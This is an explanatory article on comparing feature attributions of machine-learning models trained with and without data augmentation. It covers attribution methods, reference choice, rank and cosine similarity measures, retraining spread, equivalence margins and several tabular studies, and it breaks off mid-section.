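# Do feature attributions before and after data augmentation show that a model relies on the same evidence?

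## Attribution, augmentation and what "the same evidence" means

Feature attribution methods score how much each feature of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, contributed to a machine-learning model's output. Data augmentation adds altered or synthetic examples to a model's training data, usually because the original data are scarce or unbalanced. A developer may train one model on the original data and another on the augmented data, then compare their attributions. If the scores are similar, the developer may conclude that both models rely on the same evidence. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the scores measure and what "the same evidence" means.

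A toy classifier that labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable illustrates both matters. It adds 2 points if the review contains "excellent", adds 1 point if the review names Meridian, an invented film studio, and subtracts 2 points if the review contains "dull". A total above zero counts as favourable. The studio's name adds a point because most of the Meridian reviews in the training data happened to be favourable.

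A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes its output. The toy classifier relies on both "excellent" and "Meridian". *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) considers how likely the label would be to change if another word replaced the one in question. The review may no longer be favourable if "excellent" is replaced, but replacing "Meridian" leaves the verdict unchanged. A feature like the studio's name, which predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task, is a spurious feature. Real classifiers also pick up such features. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, mention one that learned to associate "Spielberg" with positive reviews.

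### How attribution methods score an input

The review "An excellent film from Meridian" scores 3. An attribution divides that score among the words, which requires a reference input that stands for "feature absent". *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the empty string as an example for sentiment classifiers. With the empty string as the reference, "excellent" receives 2 and "Meridian" receives 1.

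Another choice of reference is the average training review. Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, for a linear model with independent features, each feature's score is then its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose "excellent" occurs in 10% of the training reviews, "Meridian" in 40% and "dull" in 20%. The scores become 1.8 for "excellent", 0.6 for "Meridian" and 0.4 for the absence of "dull". If augmentation raised the share of Meridian reviews to 60%, and the developer used the new average as the reference, the score for "Meridian" would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 even though no weight had changed.

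With a model this small, one can read the weights directly. A deep network has no single weight for each word or pixel, so researchers have devised several ways to score each one.

The simplest attribution method is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes it for every pixel of an image. A large slope marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot. The gradient can understate a feature's importance where the output has saturated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The output rises by about 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only about 0.034, so the gradient there gives little weight to a feature responsible for the whole output.

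Integrated gradients address this by adding up slopes along the way from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of feature $i$ in a model $F$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the reference to the review. The scores add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, and in the saturated example the feature receives the full 0.993. The reference may be a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical code.

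Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to a given set of other features, and the fraction weights the sets so that the sum is an average over every order in which the features could be added. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP takes $v(S)$ to be the model's expected output given the features in $S$. They proved that only one additive attribution has three properties: the scores sum to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. Exact computation needs a value for each of the $2^d$ sets,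 so most versions of SHAP use sampling or exploit the model's structure.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. For text, LIME deletes random words, records the classifier's output for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The model's coefficients are the attributions. In one test, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one of its predictions listed "Posting", a word from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

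*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces heat maps for image classifiers. It uses the last convolutional layer of a network, which holds a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, sums the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The map therefore shows only evidence in favour of the class. Its resolution is also low, at 14 by 14 cells for one common network, and it is then stretched to the size of the picture. A studio logo in the corner of a film still might light up one or two cells.

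Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left a ball in view, that probability dropped sharply and the network predicted "tennis ball". For text, the equivalent is deleting a word. Occlusion comes closest of these methods to the definition of reliance, but photographs rarely contain grey squares, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that scores may drop simply because the network never saw such an image in training.

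An attribution is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model relies on. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility. A heat map over the words of a review looks sensible when it highlights "excellent", even if the model relied on the studio's name. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these associations equal the effect of changing a feature only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. The methods also often disagree about the same prediction.

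Training-data attribution is a different technique from feature attribution, despite the similar name. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution, which scores the parts of one input, from data attribution, which scores the training examples. One way to score an example is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the output changes. For the toy classifier, data attribution might single out a batch of glowing Meridian reviews. That would help explain where the studio's point came from, but it would not score the words of a new review.

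### Four kinds of augmentation

Some augmentation changes the input and keeps the label. Zeiler and Fergus cut ten overlapping crops, some of them mirrored, from each training photograph, assuming that a cropped photograph of a dog should still be labeled "dog". With reviews, the developer might paraphrase "An excellent film from Meridian" as "Meridian has made an excellent film". The paraphrase keeps the words "Meridian" and "excellent", and it still links the studio with praise.

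For tables, developers more often make new rows, typically because one class is rare. SMOTE, a standard method, picks a row $x$ of the rare class and a nearby row $\tilde{x}$ of the same class, and places a new row at a random point between them, $x + \lambda(\tilde{x} - x)$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the table holds word counts, and one review names Meridian while its neighbour does not, the new row may have a count of 0.4 for that word. Generative models instead learn what rows look like and sample new ones. *K-IPO* (Tyrovolas, Sofotasios and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ones. CTGAN trains a generator against a second network that is trained to distinguish real rows from synthetic ones, TVAE compresses rows into a hidden code and decodes new ones from it, and TabDDPM starts from noise and removes it step by step. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability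 of fairness* (2026) tests SMOTE and CTGAN for rebalancing the data for a heart failure algorithm.

Mixed samples combine two training examples and their labels. Mixup takes a weighted average of two inputs, say 70 to 30, and mixes their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by the area each image occupies. Neither method is designed to produce examples that a person would recognise as natural.

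A counterfactual edit changes the input just enough to make the opposite label correct. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Wang and Culotta automated this step by swapping opinion words for their antonyms and flipping the label. For example, the favourable review "An excellent film from Meridian" gets an unfavourable counterpart, "A dull film from Meridian". Once every review that mentions the studio Meridian has such a counterpart, the name occurs equally often in both classes and no longer predicts the label.

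### Keeping the features, or changing them

A developer who adds synthetic rows to a medical or fraud data set usually wants only more examples of the rare class. Specialists may already have judged the original model's leading features reasonable, and auditors may have the list on file. Tyrovolas and colleagues use "explanation drift" to describe an augmented model that stays accurate but whose explanations no longer reflect the original task. They warn that even realistic synthetic rows can amplify spurious associations. In the running example, a generator that had learned that good reviews mention Meridian would produce more such reviews and so strengthen the link.

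Counterfactual augmentation has the opposite aim. Kaushik and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on the original reviews, and its accuracy fell from 79.3% on original test reviews to 55.7% on edited ones. After training on both sets, it scored 81.7% on the original reviews and 92.0% on the edited ones. A film's genre helped predict sentiment in the original reviews but not in the combined data. Wang and Culotta used logistic regression, whose weights one can read directly. Their classifier, trained on the original Amazon book reviews, treated "free" as a sign of a bad review because the word appeared often in negative ones. Swapping in antonyms turns such a review into a positive one that still contains "free", so training on both versions should shrink the weight of "free" and enlarge the weight of "boring". They found that the augmented classifier put more emphasis on words that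 determine the label and less on other words.

Label-preserving changes can serve the same purpose. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) uses attributions to find the image regions that dominate a classifier's decision, weakens those regions, and trains on the altered images with their original labels, so that the model has to use more of the object. In projects like these, unchanged attributions would suggest that the training had failed. Agreement is desirable only when the model should keep relying on the original features.

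### Three things "the same evidence" can mean

In one sense, two models use the same evidence if the same parts of the input score highly in both. People who compare two heat maps side by side are usually checking for this. However, the comparison doesn't show which property of those parts matters. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of image patches can express that, because the colour is everywhere in the image.

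"The same evidence" can also mean that the features keep their ranking from most to least important. Tyrovolas and colleagues base their method on this meaning, accepting synthetic rows only if the ranking computed from the enlarged data stays close enough to the original one. But a ranking doesn't show how much each feature matters. If augmentation raised the studio's weight from 1 to 1.9, "excellent" would still rank first and "Meridian" second, even though the studio's name would move the score almost twice as far as before.

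In the most demanding sense, both models rely on the same evidence if they respond in the same way when someone changes a feature. Researchers have formalised this as mechanistic similarity, which compares reliance across two models. Reliance can differ even where the attributions match exactly. Suppose augmentation produced a classifier that gives 1 point for "excellent", nothing for "Meridian" alone, and 2 extra points when both occur.

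| Words in the review | Original model | Augmented model |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "excellent" only | 2 | 1 |
| "Meridian" only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 3 | 3 |

For the review with both words, the augmented model's Shapley values, measured against an empty text, are 2 for "excellent" and 1 for "Meridian". "Excellent" raises the score by 1 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, an average of 2. "Meridian" raises it by 0 or 2, an average of 1. The original model's values are also 2 and 1, and integrated gradients give the same pair for both models. Yet deleting the studio's name lowers the review's score by 1 point in the original model and by 2 in the augmented one. A review that only names the studio counts as favourable in the original model but not in the augmented one.

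Some studies directly measure how a model's predictions respond to changes in its input. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) examines models that predict which algorithm will solve a problem best. When the researchers transformed the problems, predictions changed less after augmentation, and the paper infers that augmentation reduced the models' reliance on certain features.

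Most attribution comparisons measure place or order, but the developer usually wants to know about response. Developers therefore infer that if the attributions of the original and augmented models agree, the augmented model has preserved the original's reliance. This inference requires at least that the attributions be faithful in both models, since a method that missed the studio's name both times would show perfect agreement even if the name's weight had changed. Developers also take disagreement as proof that reliance has changed, but for this they need to account for retraining spread, the amount by which attributions differ between models trained on identical data with different random seeds.

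## How the comparison is set up and scored

Augmentation can mean altering an input or retraining a model on altered data. A comparison of attributions before and after augmentation can therefore take several forms, suited to different questions.

### Three designs

A one-model comparison explains a single trained model on an input and an altered version of it, such as a review and its paraphrase. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes how researchers use this design to test attribution methods. A reliable method should give similar scores to two inputs that have similar meanings and receive the same prediction. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) use the design to test whether small errors in business records change the explanations. They summarise the result in CIES, an index that gives the most weight to the highest-ranked features.

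This design involves no second model, so it can't show the effect of training on altered data. Differences are also hard to interpret. Rotating a picture may make the model use different evidence even if its prediction stays the same, or the attribution method may be unstable. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) separated these two causes by using classifiers whose output stays exactly the same when, for example, a picture of a T-shirt shifts sideways. Some methods still produced maps that changed in ways other than shifting with the picture, and only the methods could have caused those changes. They also trained an ordinary network on randomly shifted pictures. Its predictions became almost insensitive to shifts, but its attributions followed the shifts much less closely.

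A same-inputs comparison computes feature attributions for the original model and the augmented model on the same set of inputs, which neither model saw in training. Since only the model differs, this design addresses the developer's question most directly.

An own-data comparison explains each model on its own training data. Developers can run one without noticing. InterpretML's *Group Importances* describes Explainable Boosting Machines, models that add up a separate learned contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. By default, the software computes a feature's importance as its average absolute contribution across the training set. A developer who trains one such model on the original table and another on the augmented table, then compares their importance charts, has changed both the model and the data used to explain it.

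### How a changed reference can look like a changed model

The toy film-review classifier makes the problem easy to see. When 10% of the training reviews contained "excellent", which has a weight of 2, Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gave the word a score of

$$2 \times (1 - 0.1) = 1.8 .$$

Now suppose the developer oversamples favourable reviews until half of the training reviews contain the word, and retraining happens to produce exactly the same weights. With the augmented data as the reference, the score becomes

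$$2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1.0 .$$

The score has dropped by 44%, although the two models are identical and would give every possible review the same verdict.

Averaging the size of the scores over the training data gives the opposite result. In the original data, "excellent" scores 1.8 in the 10% of reviews that contain it and −0.2 in the other 90%, so the average size is 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36. In the augmented data, it scores 1.0 in half of the reviews and −1.0 in the other half, so the average size is 1.0. A chart of overall importance would therefore show "excellent" as nearly three times as important as before, even though it would be less important in the explanation of any single review that contains it.

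Rankings can also change. If oversampling raised the share of reviews with "excellent" to 75% and left "Meridian" at 40%, "excellent" would score 0.5 and "Meridian" 0.6, and the studio's name would become the leading reason. The sign of a score can change too. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explains a function that just adds up its inputs, first against a reference of all zeros and then against 100 random points between 0 and 10, and gets drastically different SHAP values. A feature with a value of 3 would score 3 against the zeros and about −2 against the random points.

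Changing the reference data also reorders attributions in real networks. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022, *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*) trained a network to predict deaths in hospital, using 21 variables from a database of 44,918 intensive-care patients. They kept the network fixed and changed only the reference patients, raising the proportion of deaths among them from 8.8% to 50%. The ranking of the variables changed, although those at the top and bottom stayed fairly constant. Liu and colleagues recommend balanced reference data because it removed some odd-looking scores. But a developer who used unbalanced reference data for the original model and balanced data for the augmented one would get some reordering from that change alone.

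Two models explained on the same held-out inputs can still have different references. According to the SHAP library's documentation, if a user explains a tree model without supplying reference data, SHAP uses a reference based on how many training examples went down each path of the trees. The model object stores those counts, so two models trained on different data will have different references.

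*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data hardly matters as long as its distribution stays close to that of the model's training data. Adding a little noise to every row might meet that condition, but oversampling a rare class does not, because its purpose is to change the distribution. Using one reference for both models therefore has a drawback, since a reference drawn from the original data will be less typical of the augmented model's training data. A developer can run the comparison twice, once with the original data as the reference for both models and once with the augmented data, and check whether the conclusion holds.

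A sound set-up should give identical scores to identical models. To ensure this, the developer has to use the same inputs, reference input, explained output and method settings for both models.

The choice of model output to explain matters because the default differs between software packages. The SHAP documentation notes that its scores add up to log-odds for a binary XGBoost classifier but to a probability for a scikit-learn random forest. Even within one kind of model, this choice changes the apparent effect of augmentation. Oversampling a rare class typically raises the model's baseline output. Suppose the log-odds for an otherwise neutral case rise from −3 to 0 and every weight stays the same. A feature with a weight of 1 adds 1 to the log-odds in both models, but it raises the probability by 7 percentage points in the original model and by 23 in the augmented one. Both descriptions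 are correct, so the developer has to decide before the comparison which output fits the question.

The settings include everything that affects how the method approximates its scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes variation caused by sampling sets of features, by filling in absent features with reference data, and by training the model. A same-inputs comparison is meant to measure only the variation from training. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that SHAP scores for deep networks fluctuate when the reference sample is small, and that the ranking is less reliable in the middle than at either end. Sarpong and Commey recommend measuring approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget before treating a disagreement as real. They also ask researchers to state what counts as a feature, since scores for pixels and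 groups of pixels are not directly comparable, and whether they have normalised the scores or dropped their signs.

### Measures of similarity

Once the developer has two lists of scores for the same features, the next step is usually to reduce them to one number. Spearman's rank correlation compares each feature's position in the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and there are $n$ features and no ties, then

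$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Kendall's rank correlation instead counts the pairs of features that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both correlations range from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored features that the two lists have in common. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) calls this feature agreement and adopted it because practitioners described different sets of top features as a key kind of disagreement. Some also objected to differences in the order of the same top features, so the paper defines a stricter measure, rank agreement, which counts only top features that hold the same rank in both lists. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives formulas for these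 measures and for sign agreement, which counts shared top features only if they push the output in the same direction. If "Meridian" added a point in the original model and subtracted one in the augmented model, a ranking by absolute size would not show the reversal, but sign agreement would.

Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves. For two lists of scores $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}} .$$

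The score equals 1 whenever one list of attributions is a positive multiple of the other, so a model that responded twice as strongly to every feature would look the same as the original.

These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. For example, a model might have eight features whose scores, from most to least important, are 10, 5, 3, 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In one augmented model, the top two features swap scores. In another, the top four features keep their scores and the bottom four reverse their order.

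| Measure | Top two swapped | Bottom four reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.976 | 0.762 |
| Kendall | 0.929 | 0.571 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Top-3 rank agreement | 0.33 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.819 | 0.999 |

Swapping the top two features gives two rank differences of 1, so the squares sum to 2 and Spearman's $\rho = 1 - 12/504 = 0.976$. Reversing the bottom four gives differences of 3, 1, 1 and 3, whose squares sum to 20, so $\rho = 1 - 120/504 = 0.762$. Spearman is thus higher when the top feature has changed than when only four negligible features have changed order. Cosine similarity is higher for the reversal, because the bottom four scores are tiny. Top-3 overlap can't distinguish either model from the original, because both keep the same three features at the top.

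For most purposes, a change at the top of the ranking matters more than one lower down. An auditor who approved a credit model because income was its leading feature would want to know if another feature had replaced it, but would probably not care if the seventh and eighth had swapped places. Weighted measures reflect this. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), for example, compares rankings of biological molecules using a weighted version of Kendall's correlation, which usually gives more weight to swaps near the top. The correlation fell steadily as the researchers enlarged the data, but their "augmented" data contained extra columns of noise, not extra examples, so the result does not bear on augmentation in the sense used here.

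The developer also has to choose whether to average before or after comparing. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) studies bias mitigation rather than augmentation, but makes a similar before-and-after comparison. It averages each variable's absolute SHAP values over all cases, then computes Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. Averaging first can hide changes in individual cases. Suppose the original model classifies one review entirely by the word "excellent" and another entirely by "Meridian", and the augmented model does the reverse. Each word's average importance is the same in both models, although the basis for both classifications has changed. Comparing the scores review by review and then averaging the similarities would reveal the switch. The fairness paper partly addresses this by repeating its comparison within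 racial groups.

### Matching features after the input changes

In a same-inputs comparison, each pixel or word position holds the same content for both models. In a one-model comparison, the positions no longer match if the alteration moves content. For example, when a photograph of a dog is rotated, the pixel that showed its ear may now show grass. Comparing the two maps pixel by pixel would then find a large difference even if the model used the ear both times.

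For images, the usual solution is to move the map along with the picture. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, write the requirement as

$$A(t(X)) \approx t(A(X)),$$

where $X$ is the image, $t$ is the flip or rotation, and $A$ is the attribution for a given class. The map of the rotated image should match the rotated map of the original. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that several methods meet this requirement exactly when the model's output is unaffected by the transformation, but only under two further conditions. The transformation has to rearrange the pixels without blending them, and it must leave the reference input unchanged. A quarter turn of a square image meets the first condition, while a turn of 30 degrees blends neighbouring pixels and cuts off the corners. An all-black reference image looks the same after any rotation, but a random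 one does not, and methods that used random references did worse in their tests.

Features are harder to match in text, because a paraphrase can change the number of words as well as their order. "An excellent film from Meridian" and "Meridian has made an excellent film" share most of their words, but "from" in the first and "has made" in the second have no counterparts. If the paraphrase used "superb" instead of "excellent", the developer would also have to decide whether to treat the two words as one feature.

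Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, faced a similar problem with translations. They used software to align the words of each English sentence with those of its translation, then summed the scores of the translated words matched to each English word. For example, they added the scores of the German "20" and "Uhr" to get a score for "8pm". They then used Spearman's correlation to compare these totals with the scores from the English sentence.

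The way attribution scores are combined can also greatly affect the result. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and some attribution methods score every number, so the researcher has to combine those scores into one per word. Zaman and Belinkov compared two ways of doing this for a method that multiplies each number by its gradient, using the same models and sentences. The correlation between English and translated sentences was 0.06 when they averaged the scores and 0.72 when they took the square root of the sum of squares. Averaging lets positive and negative scores cancel, which squaring prevents.

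Leaving out unmatched words is simpler, but it can remove the word of most interest. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compares sentence pairs such as "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a", for which a language model predicted the same next word. To get attribution lists of equal length, the paper excludes the negation before computing cosine similarity. The result therefore covers only the shared words and can't show how much weight the model gave to "not", the only word that differs.

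Even when the features match perfectly, agreement may result from training. Some researchers train models so that their attribution maps agree across flips and rotations. Jiao and colleagues point out that if the attribution method has limited faithfulness, as Grad-CAM does, a model can learn to produce matching maps while its decisions remain sensitive to rotation. High agreement in such a model is weak evidence about what it relies on, since the training rewarded agreement directly.

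### Comparing the result with retrained copies

Suppose the developer finds a Spearman correlation of 0.80 between the attributions of the original and augmented models. That number means little on its own, because two models trained on exactly the same data would not score 1 either. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, both of which depend on a random seed. When two features are strongly correlated, a model can use either, and the seed may determine which. For one pair of features in a breast cancer data set, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that the order flipped in 48% of comparisons between retrained models.

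The remedy is to train the original model several times with different seeds and measure how similar the copies are to one another. That similarity reflects the retraining spread and is the level to expect if augmentation changed nothing. The invented numbers below show how the same 0.80 can lead to opposite conclusions.

| Average similarity (invented) | Table with strongly correlated columns | Table with unrelated columns |
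|---|---|---|
| Original vs. original, different seeds | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Original vs. augmented | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gap | 0.01 | 0.17 |

In the table with correlated columns, augmentation made no detectable difference, because changing the seed alone alters the ranking about as much. In the table with unrelated columns, the copies barely differ from one another, so a drop to 0.80 is a large change. A developer who had decided in advance to count anything above 0.75 as "the same evidence" would have passed both.

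The augmented model needs several seeds too. If the augmented copies differ a lot from one another, they will also differ from the original copies, even if their attributions are the same on average. If the augmentation is itself random, as with SMOTE or a generative model, each copy should get a freshly generated data set. Otherwise, the developer tests one batch of synthetic rows rather than the method that produced them. Giving the original copies as many training steps as the augmented ones also helps, since a larger data set often means longer training, which may change attributions by itself.

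With five original and five augmented copies of a model, there are 10 pairs of originals, 10 pairs of augmented models and 25 mixed pairs. These 45 similarities are not independent, because each model appears in nine of them, so the developer uses a permutation test, which shuffles the labels. Ten models can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the developer checks whether the real split separates the models more clearly than nearly all the others. With three copies of each, there are only ten possible splits. Even if the real one ranks first, the p-value is 0.1, which is above the usual 5% threshold, however much augmentation changed the model. Explaining more inputs doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of trained models.

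### Why a missing difference does not show equivalence

A test can find no significant difference because there is none or because there were too few copies of the model to detect one, so this result alone doesn't show that augmentation preserved the model's reasons. With three seeds per model, the permutation test described above would never find a significant difference.

The converse mistake is also possible. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* tests whether the correlation between the rankings before and after mitigation is zero, and treats a failure to reject zero as a sign that the rankings differ. With eight features, however, Spearman's correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so two rankings with a correlation of 0.70 would count as different even though they are fairly similar. With 100 features, a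 correlation of about 0.2 is significant. Rejecting zero shows only that the two rankings are related, and the paper cautions that a significant result need not mean a perfect match.

To support a claim of "no important change", the developer can set an equivalence margin before looking at the results. The margin is the largest drop in similarity that would not matter for their purpose. Suppose it is 0.05. The developer then estimates the gap between the original–original similarity and the original–augmented similarity, with a confidence interval that reflects the variation between trained models. In the invented table with correlated columns, the gap was 0.01. If the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.08, the gap would not differ significantly from zero, but a drop of 0.08 would remain possible, so the result would be inconclusive. If training more copies of the models narrowed the interval to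 between −0.01 and 0.03, the developer could conclude that any drop was smaller than the margin. An interval from 0.01 to 0.03 would support the same conclusion, even though it would also show that augmentation had a small effect.

The developer must choose a margin that suits the measure. In the eight-feature example, swapping the two leading features lowered Spearman's correlation by only 0.024, so a model with a new leading feature could pass a test with a margin of 0.05. If the auditor approved the original model's leading feature, the developer should set the margin on top-1 overlap instead, for example by requiring that the original and augmented models share a leading feature almost as often as two copies of the original do.

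## Studies on tables: feature rankings with and without synthetic data

Every row in a table has the same named columns, so researchers can compare two models' feature rankings without first matching features. In several recent studies, they trained one model on a small or unbalanced table and another on the same table with synthetic rows added, then compared which columns mattered most to each. The rankings often agreed fairly well, but even when they did, the second model did not always predict better. Some researchers also drew stronger conclusions from the agreement than it could support.

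### Agreement and accuracy in a study of 288 mothers

Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, ran one of the most detailed comparisons. They predicted which of 288 Aboriginal mothers in Western Australia had high scores on a five-question scale of psychological distress. Their main models were Explainable Boosting Machines with 20 predictors, including self-blame, loneliness and trouble sleeping. They generated synthetic rows with TVAE, CTGAN and a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that fits each column's distribution and then the dependence between columns. They added between 0.25 and 2 synthetic rows for each real one and tested every model on real mothers kept out of training.

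For each setting, the researchers computed Spearman's correlation between the importance rankings of the original and augmented models. The table below lists this correlation and the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the high-risk mothers and raises few false alarms. Without synthetic data, F1 was 0.752.

| Synthetic rows per real row | TVAE: Spearman | TVAE: F1 | CTGAN: Spearman | CTGAN: F1 | Copula: Spearman | Copula: F1 |
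|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.808 | 0.806 | 0.696 | 0.754 | 0.766 | 0.666 |
| 0.5 | 0.734 | 0.813 | 0.655 | 0.770 | 0.760 | 0.673 |
| 0.75 | 0.783 | 0.816 | 0.679 | 0.752 | 0.673 | 0.667 |
| 1.0 | 0.822 | 0.817 | 0.890 | 0.746 | 0.655 | 0.691 |
| 1.25 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.473 | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.703 |
| 1.5 | 0.747 | 0.816 | 0.448 | 0.676 | 0.520 | 0.719 |
| 1.75 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.566 | 0.678 | 0.562 | 0.712 |
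| 2.0 | 0.734 | 0.810 | 0.548 | 0.645 | 0.663 | 0.679 |

Because every correlation was positive, Wang and colleagues concluded that augmentation had generally preserved the ranking of influential predictors. They chose the TVAE model at a ratio of 1.0 for interpretation, citing its accuracy and stable explanations.

Two rankings can be positively correlated and still differ considerably. With 20 features, Spearman's formula gives $\sum_i d_i^2 = 1330\,(1-\rho)$, so a correlation of 0.822 means that a feature typically moved by about 3.4 places (the root mean square). At 0.448 the typical move was 6.1 places, and for two unrelated orderings it would be 8.2. Some of these moves may be trivial. In the chosen model, family pride, day-to-day management and trouble sleeping had importances of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.32, so a slight change could reorder them. But a midwife who checked only the top three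 factors on a dashboard would then see a different list.

Higher agreement also did not reliably mean higher accuracy. CTGAN at a ratio of 1.0 had the highest correlation in the study, 0.890, but its F1 was slightly below the original model's. CTGAN's best F1 came at a ratio of 0.5, where the correlation was only 0.655. With the copula, F1 was lowest where agreement was highest, and highest where agreement was lowest. This pattern is plausible because a model that augmentation did not change would have perfect agreement and no gain in accuracy.

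The peak of 0.890 is suspect because it could be due to chance. CTGAN's correlations at the neighbouring ratios of 0.75 and 1.25 were 0.679 and 0.473, and there is no obvious reason why one synthetic row per real row should preserve the ranking much better than slightly fewer or slightly more. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three splits of the data, with five synthetic data sets at each ratio, but they don't report how much the correlations varied.

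They also don't report how much the ranking changes when the model is retrained without synthetic data. An Explainable Boosting Machine avoids one source of error because its contributions don't have to be estimated by a separate method. But retraining can still change those contributions, especially with only a few hundred mothers, whose answers about loneliness and self-blame may be correlated. Retraining alone might therefore have lowered the correlation between rankings to 0.82. If the researchers kept the software's default of averaging importances over the training data, synthetic mothers also counted towards the augmented model's ranking.

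In *Tree-Based Machine Learning for Diagnostic Classification of Dengue Fever*, Yilmaz, Kucukakcali and Akbulut (2026) trained three tree-based algorithms on the same data set of 1,523 patients and 18 predictors. They ranked the predictors by how much each model's performance fell when they shuffled that predictor's values. The rankings from pairs of algorithms correlated at 0.600, 0.790 and 0.917, although all three algorithms ranked platelet count first, monocyte percentage second and neutrophil percentage third. All of TVAE's correlations lie within that range. The comparison is loose because the data sets differ, but the dengue results show that a correlation of about 0.8 can arise without any change to the data.

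### Similar rankings, different probabilities

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found much closer agreement on a table of 1,000 German loan applicants with 48 features. The study trained two gradient-boosting models, one on the original data and the other on data resampled with SMOTE, and compared the average size of each feature's SHAP values. The Spearman correlation between the two models was 0.96, and leading features such as checking account status kept their order. Liu concluded that resampling had damaged the models' probabilities but left their learned feature structure largely intact.

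SMOTE worsened calibration. A model is calibrated if, among applicants to whom it gives a 30% risk of default, about 30% do default. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual rates across bands of predictions. Across five data sets, two algorithms and ten seeds, SMOTE raised the mean error from 0.052 to 0.061. The error rose on every data set, including from 0.093 to 0.100 on the loan data. Liu calls this effect real but small, and found that recalibrating on held-out data could reduce the mean error to 0.021.

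A feature ranking can't register a rise in every applicant's predicted risk that leaves the features' contributions to the log-odds as they were. When resampling alters only the proportions of the two classes, a simple formula can undo the shift:

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,s} .$$

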